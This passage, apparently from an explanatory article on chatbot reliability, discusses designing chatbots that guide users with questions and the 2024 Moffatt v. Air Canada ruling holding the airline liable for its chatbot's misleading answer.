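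Developers could also design chatbots that guide users through questions instead of supplying answers. The MIT Media Lab suggests that this may be better for learning, because quick answers can weaken people's ability to manage without the tool. The approach suits a classroom better than an emergency, since someone with a sudden, severe headache needs the answer.

Courts can give companies a reason to act. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The traveller could show what the wrong answer had cost him. It would be much harder to claim damages because a general-purpose chatbot gave the wrong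 death toll for an earthquake.
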